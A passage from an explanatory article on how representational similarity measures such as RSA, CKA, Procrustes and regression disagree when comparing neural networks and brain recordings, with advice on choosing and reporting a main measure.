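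Electrode placement may cause some of the disagreement. Neurons with similar responses often lie close together, so electrodes in one place overrepresent some features. *Contravariance Theory* gives the example of a brain area with $K$ patches whose geometries are unrelated and equal in size. If the electrodes cover only one patch, RSA between the recorded neurons and the whole area is $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.25 for 16 patches. Recording more neurons from the same patch doesn't raise this score. A regression from the whole area to the recorded neurons can still be perfect, so regression and RSA disagree about the same brain area. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the comparison with electrodes in different locations.

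### How high a score has to be

Even when measures agree on a ranking, the top-ranked network may lack information that matters for the task. Cloos and colleagues tested this by adjusting random noise step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys. At each step, they trained a linear classifier to read a task variable, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion, from the artificial data. They considered a score good once the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings.

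The required score depended on both the measure and the recordings. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for these recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field required 0.8. For the frontal eye field, the classifier remained less accurate on the artificial data than on the recordings even when CKA was close to 1.

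Differences in how the measures weight components help explain this. In a simpler test with two components of unequal variance, the artificial data reached a much higher score under CKA than under angular Procrustes before it acquired the lower-variance component. When the variances were about equal, each measure captured both components.

Cloos and colleagues optimized the data only for similarity, so their experiment shows that data can score high without encoding the task variable, but not how often this happens in trained networks. A researcher can check a particular network by training a probe to decode the variable.

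### Choosing and reporting under disagreement

Reporting several measures lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Disagreement between measures can also reveal something about the networks, as it did for the vision and language models. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* notes that one measure may be enough if two are highly correlated, so adding a measure with different invariances is more useful than adding a closely related one. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes some popular measures, such as RSA and CKA, as essentially identical. Given the correlation of 0.64 above, this can be true only of certain versions, but agreement between RSA and CKA is still weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures.

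Several measures can also miss the same difference. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) used the training loss to make neurons in digit classifiers form either distinct groups, each with similar responses, or a continuum without clear groups. The standard similarity scores did not change. CKA, Procrustes and Euclidean RSA are all invariant to rotation, which mixes neurons, so using all three does not solve this problem. Bertram and colleagues recommend also comparing how the neurons are organized, by treating each neuron as a point located by its responses to the inputs.

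Combining measures can help sort networks into groups, as Wu and colleagues found with their fused score. But a combined score doesn't show why the measures disagree. For example, averaging calibrated CKA and neighbour overlap for the vision and language models could produce a moderate trend that describes neither geometry nor neighbours well.

Fixing one measure in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever gives the result they want. If someone tries five independent measures, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false positive is 23%. The choice should follow from the claim:

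| Claim about two layers | Suitable main measure |
|---|---|
| They arrange the inputs the same way, apart from rotation and overall size | Procrustes distance, after scaling |
| Linear decoders with a penalty on large weights make similar predictions from both | Debiased linear CKA |
| They hold the same linearly decodable information, even in weak directions | Regression in both directions, tested on new inputs |
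| They place the same inputs close together | Neighbour overlap, with $k$ fixed in advance |

Choosing a measure is harder when the claim is about behaviour. Bo and colleagues found that Procrustes and CKA tracked behaviour much better than regression did. *Contravariance Theory* attributes this result to the untrained networks in their comparison. It predicts that regression will do better than RSA and CKA among networks that all perform well on a hard task, but does not test this. Until someone does, researchers should rely on benchmarks with networks similar to their own.

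As a sensible compromise, researchers can name one main measure before computing any scores and add a second that differs from it in a known way. They should report both scores with their chance baselines, the rank correlation between the measures, and the pairs on which the two measures disagree most. If the checks trace the disagreement to a real difference between the networks, researchers should make their claim more specific. For example, the vision and language results support the claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not that their representations are becoming the same.
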